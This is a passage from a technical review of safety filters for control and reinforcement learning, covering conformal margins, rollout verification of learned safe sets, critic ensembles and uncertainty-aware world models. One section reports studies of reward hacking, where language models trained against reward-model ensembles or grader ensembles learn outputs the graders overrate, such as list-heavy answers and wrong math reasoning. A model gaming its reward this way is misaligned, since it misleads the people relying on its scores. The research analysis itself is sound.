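The calibrated margin may even have reflected the backup policy's weakness. The calibration states came from random moments of the drives, so some were probably on open road, and the rollouts measured how the backup policy drove from there. If it drove badly, the critic's overestimates were large and so was the margin. But a larger margin makes the filter use the backup policy more often, which makes things worse if the backup policy caused the errors.

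The lower bound protects the car only after the filter has approved an action. If the bound always holds and we ignore discounting, each approval means that the backup policy could still keep the car safe from the next state. But if the filter refuses the task policy's first action, no earlier approval ensures that the backup policy can keep the car safe. In the highway task, for example, a drive could begin with the car 0.3 units from the edge and pointing 45 degrees away from the direction of the road. A larger margin reduces wrong approvals but also causes the filter to refuse more first actions.

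### Calibrating on dangerous actions only

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, state the condition on the backup policy explicitly. In their simulated task, a planner steers a ball through a maze with a movable block, and the backup policy is to brake. They call an action a hazard if the ball touches a wall or the block during the action or the braking that follows. In all 2,500 rollouts they checked, braking brought the ball to rest with no later contact, so refusing an action was a reliable way to stay safe.

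They also calibrated a filter on hazards alone. A classifier gave each action a danger score, and they set the threshold at the 11th lowest score among 598 held-out hazards, so the filter accepts a new hazard with probability at most 2 percent. This avoids a weakness of the highway margin, whose 94 percent coverage includes stretches of empty road where an error does no harm.

The 2 percent is still an average over all hazards. Mootz and colleagues built three filters that differed in how they processed the camera images, and each accepted about 2 percent of held-out hazards. One that used image features that no longer tracked the block accepted 15.3 percent of the hazards the block caused. A filter with its own image network, trained only on the safety labels, accepted 2.9 percent of those hazards.

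Without a filter, 48 percent of the planner's runs ended in contact with a wall or the block. With the separately trained image network, 7 percent did, and the ball reached just as many goals. But the conformal bound does not apply to these runs, because the calibration data came from random actions, not the planner's.

### An ensemble with a margin for each member

Tabbara and colleagues also combined their five critics into one filter. Each critic $j$ keeps its own margin $q_j$, and the task policy may act if at least one critic approves:

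$$\max_j\ \big[V_j(y') - q_j\big] > 0$$

If no critic approves, the filter switches to the backup policy of the critic with the highest lower bound. One version of the filter chooses the backup policy again at every step, while the other keeps the same one until the task policy may act again.

A single critic can overrule the other four, but the margins limit the damage. Critic 2's margin is 1.5 larger than critic 3's, so critic 2 has to score a state 1.5 higher to have the same influence. The ensemble that made a fresh choice at every step had violations in 4 percent of drives, and the version that didn't had them in 6 percent. The five critics averaged about 8 percent on their own.

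Tabbara and colleagues describe the ensemble's 4 percent violation rate as matching the best critic, but the ensemble had two violations and critic 3 had one. Fifty drives are too few to tell them apart. When they combined only critics 1 and 2, the rate was 12 percent, compared with 8 percent for critic 1 alone. The ensemble thus reduces the harm from a bad member but has not beaten its best one. An engineer who has calibrated all five critics could instead use the one with the smallest margin, which was the best critic here.

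The conformal guarantee is weaker for the ensemble than for a single critic, because a wrong approval can result if just one of the five lower bounds is too high. If each may fail in 6 percent of cases, the chance that at least one fails can be as high as 30 percent. Calibrating each critic at $\alpha = 0.012$ would bring that limit back to 6 percent but require larger margins. Each critic's approval also covers only its own backup policy, and another critic's policy may take over a step later.

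### Certifying the finished filter

None of these margins guarantees a crash-free drive, so Tabbara and colleagues added the second stage described earlier, which tests the finished filter on complete drives. Let $k$ be the number of failures in $N$ drives from fresh starting states.

When $k = 0$, the rank argument for complete drives is enough. For other values of $k$, Tabbara and colleagues state that the probability of a safe drive follows a Beta distribution with parameters $N-k$ and $k+1$. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) had given the same formula for learned safe sets.

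For example, the ensemble failed in 2 of 50 drives, so the distribution is Beta(48, 3), with a mean of 94.1 percent and a 5th percentile of 87.9 percent. We could therefore claim with 95 percent confidence that at most 12.1 percent of drives fail, which is three times the observed rate.

The same number follows from a classical method, the exact binomial bound that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. It looks for the failure probability $p$ at which so few failures would be a surprise:

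$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{N}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{N-i} = 0.05$$

For $N = 50$ and $k = 2$, the solution is $p = 0.121$. If the filter's true failure rate were 12.1 percent, 50 drives would include two or fewer failures only 5 percent of the time. The two methods always agree, because the sum equals the probability that a Beta variable with parameters $N-k$ and $k+1$ is at most $1-p$.

*On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* (Coppola and Mazo, 2025) shows that the conformal derivation of this result is invalid. Conformal prediction requires choosing $\alpha$ before seeing the data, but the proofs by Lin and Bansal and by Tabbara and colleagues set $\alpha = (k+1)/(N+1)$ after counting the failures.

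To see why the order matters, suppose the engineer fixes $\alpha = 3/51$ before running 50 drives. The conformal bound is the result of the 48th safest drive. If two drives fail, the 48th is safe, and the method predicts that the next drive will be safe. If three fail, the 48th is a failure, and the prediction allows the next drive to be either safe or unsafe. The guaranteed coverage of 94 percent averages over both cases and always counts the useless prediction in the second as correct, so it does not estimate how often the filter fails.

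Coppola and Mazo recommend exact binomial intervals instead. The numbers are the same, so little changes in practice, but the justification and the meaning change. The failure rate is a fixed unknown number, and the method produces an upper limit that is correct in at least 95 percent of repetitions.

The bound holds only if the drives are independent and the engineer chose the filter before running them. Testing a sequence of margins until one passes requires a further correction. The bound also applies only to starting states and traffic like those in the test, where the other cars never brake or swerve. Showing with 95 percent confidence that at most 1 percent of drives fail takes 299 drives without a failure, and showing that at most 1 in 10,000 fail takes almost 30,000.

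### Correcting a learned safe set

A conformal margin responds to every large overestimate, including harmless ones. If the critic scores a state at 8 and the backup policy achieves 3, the error is 5 although the car stays safe. Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, used rollouts to find a correction that depends only on failures:

$$\delta = \max\{\,V_\theta(y) : \text{the backup policy fails from } y\,\}$$

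By definition, the backup policy succeeds from every state that scores above $\delta$. Nobody can check every state, so Lin and Bansal estimate $\delta$ in rounds. They sample $N$ states that score above the current estimate, run the backup policy from each, and raise the estimate to the highest score among those that fail. They stop when a round has no failures, usually after three or four rounds. They used 75,683 rollouts per round, enough to conclude that at most 0.1 percent of the states above the final estimate are unsafe, with a $10^{-16}$ probability of error.

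They tested this on DeepReach, a method that trains a network to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi equation by minimizing the equation's residual. For a simulated car avoiding a round obstacle of radius 0.25 meters, they stopped one network's training after 8,000 of the usual 100,000 passes. Its correction was 0.3728, more than the obstacle's radius. A fully trained network had a correction of −0.0016, so its estimates were slightly too pessimistic. When they sampled a million states from each corrected set, at most 0.0032 percent were unsafe.

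The undertrained network's mistakes clustered around one heading, but the correction shrank the safe set everywhere. To avoid this, Lin and Bansal trained another network to predict the outcomes of a million rollouts, sorted the states into ten groups by predicted outcome and computed a correction for each group. The verified safe set grew by 35 percent. This margin varies with the state, and rollouts determine its size.

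In a harder problem with three cars and nine state variables, a single correction removed 26 percent of the learned safe set. One badly misjudged state is enough to raise $\delta$, so Lin and Bansal's 2023 method tolerates some failures and accounts for them with the binomial bound. Lowering the assured safety level from 99.999 to 99.974 percent raised the verified share of the state space from 56 to 81 percent. In another test on this problem, Lin and Bansal found 731 failures in 3,684,118 rollouts, so the safe share is above 99.979 percent with 90 percent confidence.

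In a rocket-landing task with no-fly zones, the original value network had no region that met a 99.99 percent safety target. After the network was retrained directly on rollout outcomes, 19 percent of the state space met the target.

*Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (Feng, Qiu and Bansal, 2025) used the same verification to compare training methods. It reports that a network trained only on residuals can be far from the true safety value even when its training loss looks low. This is the same mismatch as the one between Bellman error and value error, but for safety values instead of rewards.

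In one test, Feng and colleagues used a drone that moves only up and down, which is simple enough for a grid solver to compute the true values. The network trained only on residuals had a mean squared value error of 7.81, and no part of its safe set passed verification. They then added training targets from simulated trajectories, which they found by searching for control sequences that keep the drone away from the floor and ceiling. The error fell to 0.009, and the verified safe set covered 24.6 percent of the state space, close to the 26.2 percent covered by the true safe set. For a simulated race car, the verified share rose from zero to 76 percent.

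A correction can also push the scores of safe states into the unsafe range. In *Reachability Barrier Networks* (Kim, Sharpless and colleagues, 2025), the filter adjusts the task policy's actions gradually instead of switching. With three simulated cars, 0.8 to 2.2 percent of runs started in a state that the network scored as safe and ended in a collision. Kim and colleagues lowered all scores by an amount based on 3 million rollouts, and then no run that started with a safe score ended in a collision. But the share of runs that stayed safe despite starting with an unsafe score rose from zero to between 6.8 and 16 percent.

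### What rollouts require

All these methods need a system that can start in any chosen state, follow the backup policy and crash without consequences. Lin and Bansal's procedure takes 230,000 to 300,000 rollouts in three or four rounds, and every round but the last includes failures. In practice, these methods need a simulator, and the result is only as good as its model of the real machine. Tabbara and colleagues' filter also needs the equations of motion while it drives, to predict the next state. Huriot and colleagues avoid both requirements by using TD residuals.

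The starting states also matter. Lin and Bansal sample them uniformly, so 99.9 percent safety refers to the volume of the state space, not to how often a car visits each part of it. A car that spends most of its time in the remaining 0.1 percent could fail often. Tabbara and colleagues take their calibration states from actual drives, which avoids this problem but ties the margin to how the car drove during those drives.

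Rollout-based verification also does not cover the worst case. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) contrasts it with deterministic methods, which track every state the system could reach. These can give stronger guarantees, but it is difficult to follow whole sets of states through the nonlinear layers of the policy's network.

When the equations of motion are unknown, engineers can learn them from data, but they must then also account for the learned model's errors. *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2024) trains several models and assumes that the true motion lies within a fixed multiple of the spread of their predictions. The resulting safe set is valid if that assumption holds, but Wang, Borquez and Bansal describe the spread as a heuristic measure of uncertainty. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026)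 instead puts conformal intervals around a learned model's predictions and checks whether the system is likely to stay safe over a fixed number of steps. Calibrating those intervals requires recorded motion of the real system, but no rollouts that end in a crash.

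## Ensembles of critics and reward models that share an error

When rollouts are too dangerous or too slow, an engineer can train several critics for the same job and use their disagreement to estimate the error. The critics in such an ensemble usually have the same design and training data and differ only in their random initial weights, as the five highway critics did. Training should bring their scores together where the data are dense, but the scores should spread out where the data are sparse, because each critic extrapolates from a different starting point. A filter can then set a larger margin in unfamiliar states, without needing any crashes, by subtracting a multiple of the spread from the average score.

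The spread can reveal errors that do not appear in TD residuals, but only if the critics are wrong in different ways. In the earlier missing-transition example, the data contain nothing after state B, so a critic can give B any value without a Bellman error. Five critics with different initial weights might value B at 3, −2, 5, 0 and −6, all with zero residual on the data. Their disagreement shows that the data do not determine B's value.

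### The error that all members share

Write the score of critic $i$ in a given state as

$$Q_i = V + c + \xi_i$$

where $V$ is the true value, $c$ is the error that all the critics have in common and $\xi_i$ is the individual error of critic $i$. The difference between two critics is $\xi_i - \xi_j$. Both $V$ and $c$ drop out, so the spread estimates only the individual errors.

Suppose five critics score a state at 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1, and the true value is −0.5. The mean is 2.0 and the standard deviation is 0.063. The mean minus two standard deviations is still about 1.9, so the filter allows an action that leads to a certain crash. The mean is too high by 2.5, or about 40 standard deviations.

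More critics would not help. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out the variances for groups of language models that grade text, and the algebra is the same for critics. If the shared and individual errors are independent and average zero, then for $N$ members

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{error of the mean}) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\xi)}{N}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{spread}^2] = \frac{N-1}{N}\,\mathrm{Var}(\xi)$$

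Suppose the critics' shared error has a standard deviation of 2 meters and each critic's individual error has a standard deviation of 0.5 meters. A single critic is then typically wrong by 2.06 meters, the average of five critics by 2.01 meters, and the average of a hundred by 2.00 meters. The spread among the critics' estimates is about half a meter in both ensembles.

The spread can also be far larger than the error of the critics' average. If a hundred critics have individual errors of 2 meters and no shared error, their average is typically wrong by only 0.2 meters, so a margin equal to the spread would be ten times the typical error.

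Afrin and Shihab prove that no statistical method can recover the shared error from the scores alone. If any amount is added to the true value and subtracted from every member's error, all the scores stay the same. The five scores above fit a true value of 2.0 with tiny errors just as well as a true value of −0.5 with errors of about 2.5. Telling these cases apart requires an outside measurement or an extra assumption.

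Noise in the outside measurement can look exactly like a shared error. On a slippery road, the result of one rollout is partly luck. If the engineer subtracts that result from all five scores, the luck shifts all five measured errors equally. Afrin and Shihab remove this effect by using two measurements with independent noise. They compute each member's error against both and take the covariance between the two sets of errors, in which the noise averages out. For a safety critic, this would mean two rollouts from each state. A flaw in the simulator would not average out, because it would affect both rollouts. Afrin and Shihab therefore consider the method most credible when the two measurements come from different mechanisms.

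A shared error can come from anything the members have in common. If all five critics use the distance function that misses a glass barrier, all five estimate 50 meters of free space. Training can also turn individual errors into shared ones.

### Shared and independent training targets

In *Why So Pessimistic?*, Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) found this problem in a common way of training ensembles for offline reinforcement learning. An offline learner has a fixed dataset and can't try actions, so it gets no new experience to correct a critic that overrates an unfamiliar action. Many methods therefore judge actions by a lower confidence bound, the ensemble's mean score minus a multiple of its standard deviation.

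The designer has to decide what each critic learns from. With independent targets, critic $i$ uses only its own estimate for the next step:

$$r + \gamma\, Q_i(y',u')$$

With shared targets, all critics learn from one cautious number:

$$r + \gamma\,\Big[\operatorname{mean}_j Q_j(y',u') - \operatorname{SD}_j\, Q_j(y',u')\Big]$$

Shared targets add caution at every step, but they also pass any error in the target to every critic. A shared target combines the critics' estimates of later states into one number, so their spread reflects only how differently they fit the latest target. With independent targets, each critic trains on its own estimates of later states, so disagreement about distant states carries back to earlier ones.

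Ghasemipour and colleagues make this exact for infinitely wide networks, for which the result of training has a formula. Let $C$ be a matrix whose entry in row $p$ and column $q$ gives the effect of the target for logged step $q$ on the estimate for the state and action that follow step $p$. Let $\zeta_i$ be the part of critic $i$'s estimates that comes from its initial weights after fitting one round of targets. Over many rounds, training applies the sum $B = 1 + \gamma C + \gamma^2 C^2 + \dots$, and the amount subtracted for caution approaches

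$$\text{independent: } \operatorname{SD}_i\big[B\,\zeta_i\big] \qquad\qquad \text{shared: } B\,\operatorname{SD}_i\big[\zeta_i\big]$$

A standard deviation is never negative, so independent targets never raise the estimate. With shared targets, the standard deviation is computed first and then multiplied by $B$. Since $C$ can have negative entries, the resulting penalty can be negative, and subtracting it then makes the estimate more optimistic.

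For example, suppose the critics' standard deviation is 1 after the first logged step and 3 after the second, and $\gamma = 0.5$. Suppose also that lowering the second step's target by 1 raises the estimate after the first step by 1, and that the steps have no other effect on these estimates. Caution lowers the second target by $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$, which raises the estimate after the first step by 1.5. Subtracting the standard deviation of 1 after the first step leaves that estimate 0.5 higher than it would be without caution. If the targets were independent and the critics' differences after the two steps were uncorrelated, the estimate would be about 1.8 lower than without caution.

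Cases where shared targets make an estimate more optimistic are easy to produce. Ghasemipour and colleagues generated 1,000 small random datasets for linear critics and excluded those on which training would diverge. In 221 of the remaining datasets, shared targets made at least one estimate more optimistic.

They then built MSG, an offline learning method with independent targets, and tested it on mazes in which a simulated four-legged robot has to reach the opposite corner. The data consist of runs along arbitrary paths, and the robot gets a reward only at the goal. The table compares MSG with implicit Q-learning (IQL), the best earlier method in the comparison, which does not use an ensemble-based penalty. Higher scores are better.

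| Maze and dataset | IQL | MSG, 4 critics | MSG, 64 critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, "play" | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Medium, "diverse" | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| Large, "play" | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large, "diverse" | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

The versions with shared targets failed completely on these mazes with both 4 and 64 critics, although their code differed from MSG's by only two lines. On easier walking and running tasks, 4 critics with shared mean-minus-deviation targets did worse than a single critic. With 4 critics, sharing the lowest of their estimates worked as well as MSG, but with 64 critics the results dropped sharply on 7 of 12 datasets.

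Three ensemble designs in which the critics share most of their network weights were also unreliable in the mazes, failing at most settings. Sharing weights sped up training considerably. An ensemble with one common network body and 64 separate output layers trained about eight times as fast as 64 separate networks. But all three designs leave the critics less able to differ from one another.

These results are good evidence that the spread of independently trained critics contains useful information about which actions the data support, but they don't show that the spread equals the critics' error. The scores measure how well the robot did its task, and Ghasemipour and colleagues subtracted either 4 or 8 standard deviations, choosing whichever gave better results on each task. In the five-critic example, subtracting even 8 standard deviations would leave the critics' score at 1.5 in a state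 with a true value of −0.5.

Ghasemipour and colleagues also had to add a separate penalty on actions outside the data when they used MSG on some narrow datasets, such as those that contain only expert behavior. They explain that an ensemble can't make accurate predictions about bad actions if the data contain none. Logs of careful driving also lack examples of bad actions.

### Reward models that learn the same mistakes

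Language models provide a second test. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two responses a person would prefer, then use its scores to improve a language model. They can generate several responses and keep the one with the highest score, or use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more likely. Both methods favor responses that the reward model overrates. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises without a matching rise in quality.

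In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested whether ensembles prevent reward hacking. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which determined the sample of text each copy learned from. They then fine-tuned each copy five times for each of three tasks, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. A fine-tuning ensemble combines five reward models from one pretraining run, and a pretraining ensemble combines one from each of five runs.

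The 25 models performed almost equally on ordinary test data. At the largest size, their accuracy at predicting which summary people preferred averaged 71.4 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.8. But when one reward model chose the best of several responses, models from other pretraining runs scored that response clearly lower than models from the same run did. Two models from different runs also disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. Models from the same pretraining run thus share errors, and a fine-tuning ensemble cannot reveal them because all its members come from one run.

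More varied ensembles gave better results. On the summary task, Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger reward model to compare the chosen summaries with those of the original language model. The chosen summaries won 90 percent of the time when a pretraining ensemble picked them, 87.3 percent when a fine-tuning ensemble did, and 85.3 percent when a single reward model did.

Eisenstein and colleagues found that subtracting a margin of one standard deviation from the average of the five scores generally made little difference. The plain average usually performed best or close to it, although subtracting the margin did slightly better for the smaller models on the summary task. Most of the benefit therefore came from averaging out individual errors rather than from penalizing disagreement.

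Reinforcement learning moved the language model further from its original behavior and caused more over-optimization. The larger reward model's scores sometimes fell while the training score kept rising. This happened most with single reward models and in many cases with fine-tuning ensembles, but it happened with pretraining ensembles only at the smallest size. The larger reward model had learned from the same human preferences as the smaller ones, so it could share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues found more reward hacking when they used PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those preferences, as the judge. ACoFi's evaluation has a similar weakness because the same critic controls the filter and counts the unsafe steps.

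They also found five changes in behavior that even the pretraining ensembles did not prevent:

- An assistant trained to be helpful wrote about half its answers as lists, compared with about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data.
- Summaries trained for quality became twice as long.
- The longest sequence of text those summaries shared with their source also doubled.
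- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became much shorter.
- Those summaries also left out most of the numbers they had once included, which made them less specific.

The ensemble members all scored these changes as improvements. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning moves the responses far from the training data, into regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way. The search for a high score thus leads to shared errors, because individual errors partly cancel in the average and responses that exploit them gain less.

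This effect grows with the number of candidate responses the search covers. Suppose all candidates are equally good and a large ensemble has averaged away its individual errors. Let the shared errors be independent between responses and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. The highest-scoring response is then overrated by 3.1 on average with 10 candidates and by 5.0 with 100. Afrin and Shihab prove that, if large errors are rare enough, the average overrating grows no faster than the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates, apart from a constant offset.

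A backup policy searches in the same way when it picks the highest-scoring action. But a constant offset in the scores, which is harmless when developers choose among responses, can push an unsafe action over a safety filter's fixed threshold.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) supports the conclusion that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. The paper analyzes a language model trained on the average of $n$ independently drawn reward models. As $n$ grows, its true performance approaches that of a model trained on the average over all possible reward models, and the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. If this average equals the true reward, a large enough ensemble eliminates reward hacking. But if all the reward models tend to overrate lists, a larger ensemble only brings the language model closer to one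 trained on a reward that overrates lists. This analysis is purely theoretical.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which several language models graded another model's solutions to school math problems during training. Accuracy rose at first, then fell with longer training while the ensemble's score kept rising. The trained model had found patterns of reasoning that most of the graders approved even though the answers were wrong. Training with a single grader had collapsed in the same way, and the ensemble only made the reward curve smoother.

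### When disagreement equals error

Disagreement does equal error, on average, if the ensemble is calibrated. Suppose a share $p$ of the critics that a training procedure could produce score a state as safe. Two of them, picked at random, disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. Calibration here means that, among all the states with this value of $p$, a share $p$ really are safe. A randomly picked critic is then wrong if it predicts safety in an unsafe state or danger in a safe one, which has probability

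$$p(1-p) + (1-p)\,p = 2p(1-p)$$

For $p = 0.8$, both probabilities are 32 percent. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) establishes the general result for classifiers. It also reports that two networks trained separately on the same task disagreed on unlabeled test data about as often as each one was wrong. An engineer could therefore estimate an error rate without labels or, for a safety critic, without rollouts.

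The equality fails when the ensemble is miscalibrated. If only half the states with $p = 0.8$ are safe, a randomly chosen critic is wrong 50 percent of the time, but two critics still disagree only 32 percent of the time. In the example with scores near 2.0, every critic wrongly predicts safety, so disagreement is zero. Even a calibrated ensemble gives only the rate of wrong classifications, not the number of meters an engineer should add to a threshold.

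Kirsch and Gal (2022) object in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that the result is hard to use where it is most needed. They found that an ensemble's calibration can get worse as disagreement increases, and checking the calibration on new data requires labels. For a safety critic, getting those labels means running the rollouts that the ensemble was supposed to replace.

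*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) is the standard early benchmark of calibration under distribution shift. Among other tests, it compares methods on images corrupted at five levels of severity. Every method's uncertainty estimates got worse as the shift increased, and good calibration on ordinary test images did not ensure good calibration on corrupted ones. Ensembles of separately trained networks generally performed best under shift.

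Ghasemipour and colleagues cite this benchmark as a reason to use ensembles. It supports choosing them over the alternatives it tested, but it doesn't show that their spread is accurate enough to set a margin. The benchmark's image corruptions also don't depend on the network's predictions, whereas training against a reward model favors responses that the model overrates. The experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues are therefore closer to the case of a controller trained to maximize its critic's score. Disagreement between their reward models increased during reinforcement learning, but the models all still rewarded the five harmful changes.

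### Letting uncertainty steer the training

Uncertainty estimates can also be useful during training, even if their scale is wrong, as long as they indicate where the critic should be more cautious.

*Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2025) uses uncertainty estimates to improve conservative safety critics, which learn to overestimate danger. Too much conservatism makes large areas look equally dangerous, so the task policy cannot learn which way leads to safety. The paper's Uncertain Safety Critic (USC) is more conservative only where it is uncertain. It is a single network that predicts future cost, so a high score means danger.

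For each logged state and action, USC computes

$$h = g^\top \Big(\sum_i g_i\, g_i^\top + \delta I\Big)^{-1} g$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the critic's prediction with respect to the network weights. The sum runs over the gradients $g_i$ for a batch of logged examples, and $\delta I$ is a small term that keeps the matrix invertible. The result is large if the prediction depends on combinations of weights that the batch barely constrains. USC weights the conservative part of its training by $\log(1+h)$ and doubles the weight when the predicted cost is above the batch average.

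USC then tries to reduce the uncertainty. For the most uncertain examples, it computes an artificial target from nearby examples with more certain predictions, giving closer ones more weight. These targets add no new information about the environment, and a small hazard surrounded by safe examples could get a target that is too low. As written, the formula also averages the costs of single steps, although the critic predicts the total cost of many steps, which would lower its predictions.

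Bethell and colleagues report about 40 percent fewer safety violations. The only comparison they calculate in the text that comes close to this figure is with a controller that has no safety mechanism. The table gives average cost and reward per run during training on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Lower cost and higher reward are better, and each task had a cost budget of 5.0.

| Task | No safety critic: cost / reward | Ordinary critic: cost / reward | Conservative critic: cost / reward | USC: cost / reward |
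|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal2 | 5.36 / 8.74 | 5.65 / 7.54 | 5.28 / 8.65 | 5.05 / 8.84 |
| CarButton1 | 9.50 / 6.20 | 5.96 / 5.12 | 5.57 / 5.48 | 6.02 / 6.38 |
| CarButton2 | 10.30 / 7.51 | 4.04 / 2.48 | 6.49 / 6.45 | 6.32 / 7.69 |

In CarButton1, USC reduced cost by 37 percent compared with no safety critic, but both older critics had slightly lower costs than USC. In CarGoal2, USC had the lowest cost of the four, 11 percent below the ordinary critic's. Its advantage in reward was more consistent, with the highest reward in all three tasks. USC thus seems to reduce the reward lost to safe training more than it makes training safer.

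The simulator adds to these costs each time the car touches a hazard or a wrong button, so they are stronger evidence of real failures than the critic-based scores in the ACoFi experiments. After training, Bethell and colleagues ran each controller ten more times. USC completed the task every time, while the controller with the ordinary critic succeeded in half the CarButton1 runs and none of the CarButton2 runs. But USC's average cost in CarGoal2 was 20.3, about four times the budget, and it was also well over budget in both button tasks.

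Bethell and colleagues call the uncertainty estimates well calibrated because a graph shows prediction error rising almost steadily with predicted uncertainty. This shows that the estimates can rank predictions by reliability, but calibration also requires the uncertainty to match the size of the error. If predicted uncertainties of 1, 2 and 3 went with errors of 10, 20 and 30, the error would rise perfectly steadily, but a margin equal to the uncertainty would cover only a tenth of it.

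Upadhyay (2026), in *UNIQ*, combines an ensemble with conformal prediction for offline reinforcement learning. UNIQ extends IQL, which has a setting that determines how optimistic its value estimates are. IQL uses the same setting everywhere, while UNIQ adjusts it for each state in three steps:

1. Train three critics and compute the standard deviation $\sigma(y)$ of their scores in state $y$.
2. Compute the average critic's TD residuals on a held-out fifth of the dataset and take the conformal 90 percent bound $q$ on their size.
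3. Divide $\sigma(y)$ by $q$, and make the value estimate more cautious as the ratio increases.

The conformal guarantee covers only the next residual from the same dataset, not the ensemble's spread or the value error. Because $q$ is the same in every state, dividing by it rescales the spread but cannot correct the error in states where the critics agree on a wrong value. Upadhyay acknowledges that $q$ is a scale factor rather than a guarantee for individual states.

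The paper nevertheless states that the spread exceeds $q$ in at most 10 percent of familiar states. The proof relies on the claim that spread and residuals are both small in familiar states and large in unfamiliar ones, but this does not establish the 10 percent limit. In the missing-transition example, every residual on the data is zero, so $q$ is zero, but the critics disagree about state A. The spread then exceeds $q$ in every state from which the data contain a step.

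UNIQ improved on IQL's published scores in all nine simulated walking and running tasks, with an average of 85.2 compared with 81.6. An ensemble method called EDAC reached 92.9, but Upadhyay estimates that it needs about ten times as much memory.

UNIQ's ablation tests don't show that calibration caused the improvement. In one Hopper task, the full method scored 59.3 and the version without conformal scaling scored 16.1. But the two versions also subtracted different multiples of the spread from the training targets. The full method used a multiple of 0, and the version without scaling used 1. When both used 1, the full method scored 13.7, slightly worse than the version without scaling. Across the four tasks tested with both versions at 1, scaling raised the average score from 45.2 to 48.0, with only one training run per task.

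A version with a single critic, which has no spread, averaged 59.1 on the same four tasks, compared with 59.4 for the full method. Upadhyay attributes the single critic's good result to the choice of tasks and settings. Another possible reason is that UNIQ's critics all learn from the same action-value network, so their spread leaves out much of the disagreement about later states that MSG's independent targets preserve.

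Neither the USC paper nor the UNIQ paper reports calibration outside the training data. Bethell and colleagues do not say which data they used to plot error against uncertainty. Upadhyay draws the calibration and training transitions from the same dataset, and does not report how often the residuals stay below $q$ in the states that the trained controller visits.

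## World-model disagreement as an alarm for unfamiliar situations

An ensemble can predict the robot's next state instead of a safety score. Disagreement among its members then indicates where the data are insufficient to predict what an action will do. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, built a safety filter called UNISafe on this idea. It counts a step with disagreement above a threshold as a failure, just like a collision, and the critic learns to keep the robot away from such steps. UNISafe does not convert the disagreement into a margin on the critic's value.

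### A car that jumps out of a hazard

UNISafe's critic learns inside a latent world model, a learned simulator. An encoder compresses each camera image, together with a summary of earlier ones, into a list of numbers called the latent state. A second network predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action, and a classifier detects from the latent state whether the robot has failed. The critic and the backup policy train on predicted runs (called "imagination") that start from recorded states, so no robot has to crash during this stage.

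A world model's predictions can be badly wrong where its training data have gaps. In one of Seo and colleagues' examples, the training images never showed a simulated car entering a rectangular hazard. When the world model predicted a drive into the hazard, the car jumped out of it to a safe position. A critic trained on predictions like this learns that driving into the hazard is harmless. Its TD residuals could all be near zero, because its values are consistent with the predicted steps.

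UNISafe checks the state before the jump together with the action, because that combination is unfamiliar. The predicted state after the jump shows a car on open ground, which looks ordinary, so a detector that checked only that state would miss the problem.

### Separating ignorance from noise

Seo and colleagues freeze the trained world model and train a separate ensemble of 5 or 10 small networks on the same recorded steps. Each network takes a latent state and an action, and predicts the mean and variance of a normal distribution over the next latent state.

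Two things can make the next state uncertain. On an icy road, the same steering command leads to different positions, and more data would not change that. This is noise, or aleatoric uncertainty. The other cause is ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty, which more data would reduce. Only ignorance indicates an unfamiliar situation, but the members' mean predictions can also differ because of noise in the data. UNISafe therefore measures disagreement with the Jensen-Rényi divergence:

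$$u = H\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\Big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k), \qquad H(p) = -\log \int p(z)^2\, dz$$

Here $p_k$ is the distribution that member $k$ predicts, and $H$ is an entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. The first term is the spread of the pooled predictions. The second subtracts the average spread of the members' individual predictions, which represents noise.

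For two members that predict a single number with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and with means a distance $d$ apart, the formula becomes

$$u = \log 2 - \log\big(1 + e^{-d^2/(4\sigma^2)}\big)$$

Suppose the means are 1 apart. If $\sigma = 0.1$, the two predictions hardly overlap and $u$ is 0.69, the maximum for two members. If $\sigma = 2$, both members predict a very noisy outcome and $u$ is only 0.03.

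### Unfamiliarity as a kind of failure

With a disagreement threshold $\epsilon$, UNISafe replaces the distance to failure $l(z)$ in latent state $z$ with

$$\tilde l(z,u) = \min\{\,l(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon - u)\,\}$$

where $u$ is the disagreement about the step that led to $z$, and $\kappa$ is a positive constant. The result is negative if the classifier detects a failure or if the disagreement exceeds $\epsilon$. Formally, the state is now the pair $(z,u)$. In practice, the critic's network does not receive $u$ as an input, and uncertainty affects it only through $\tilde l$ in the training target.

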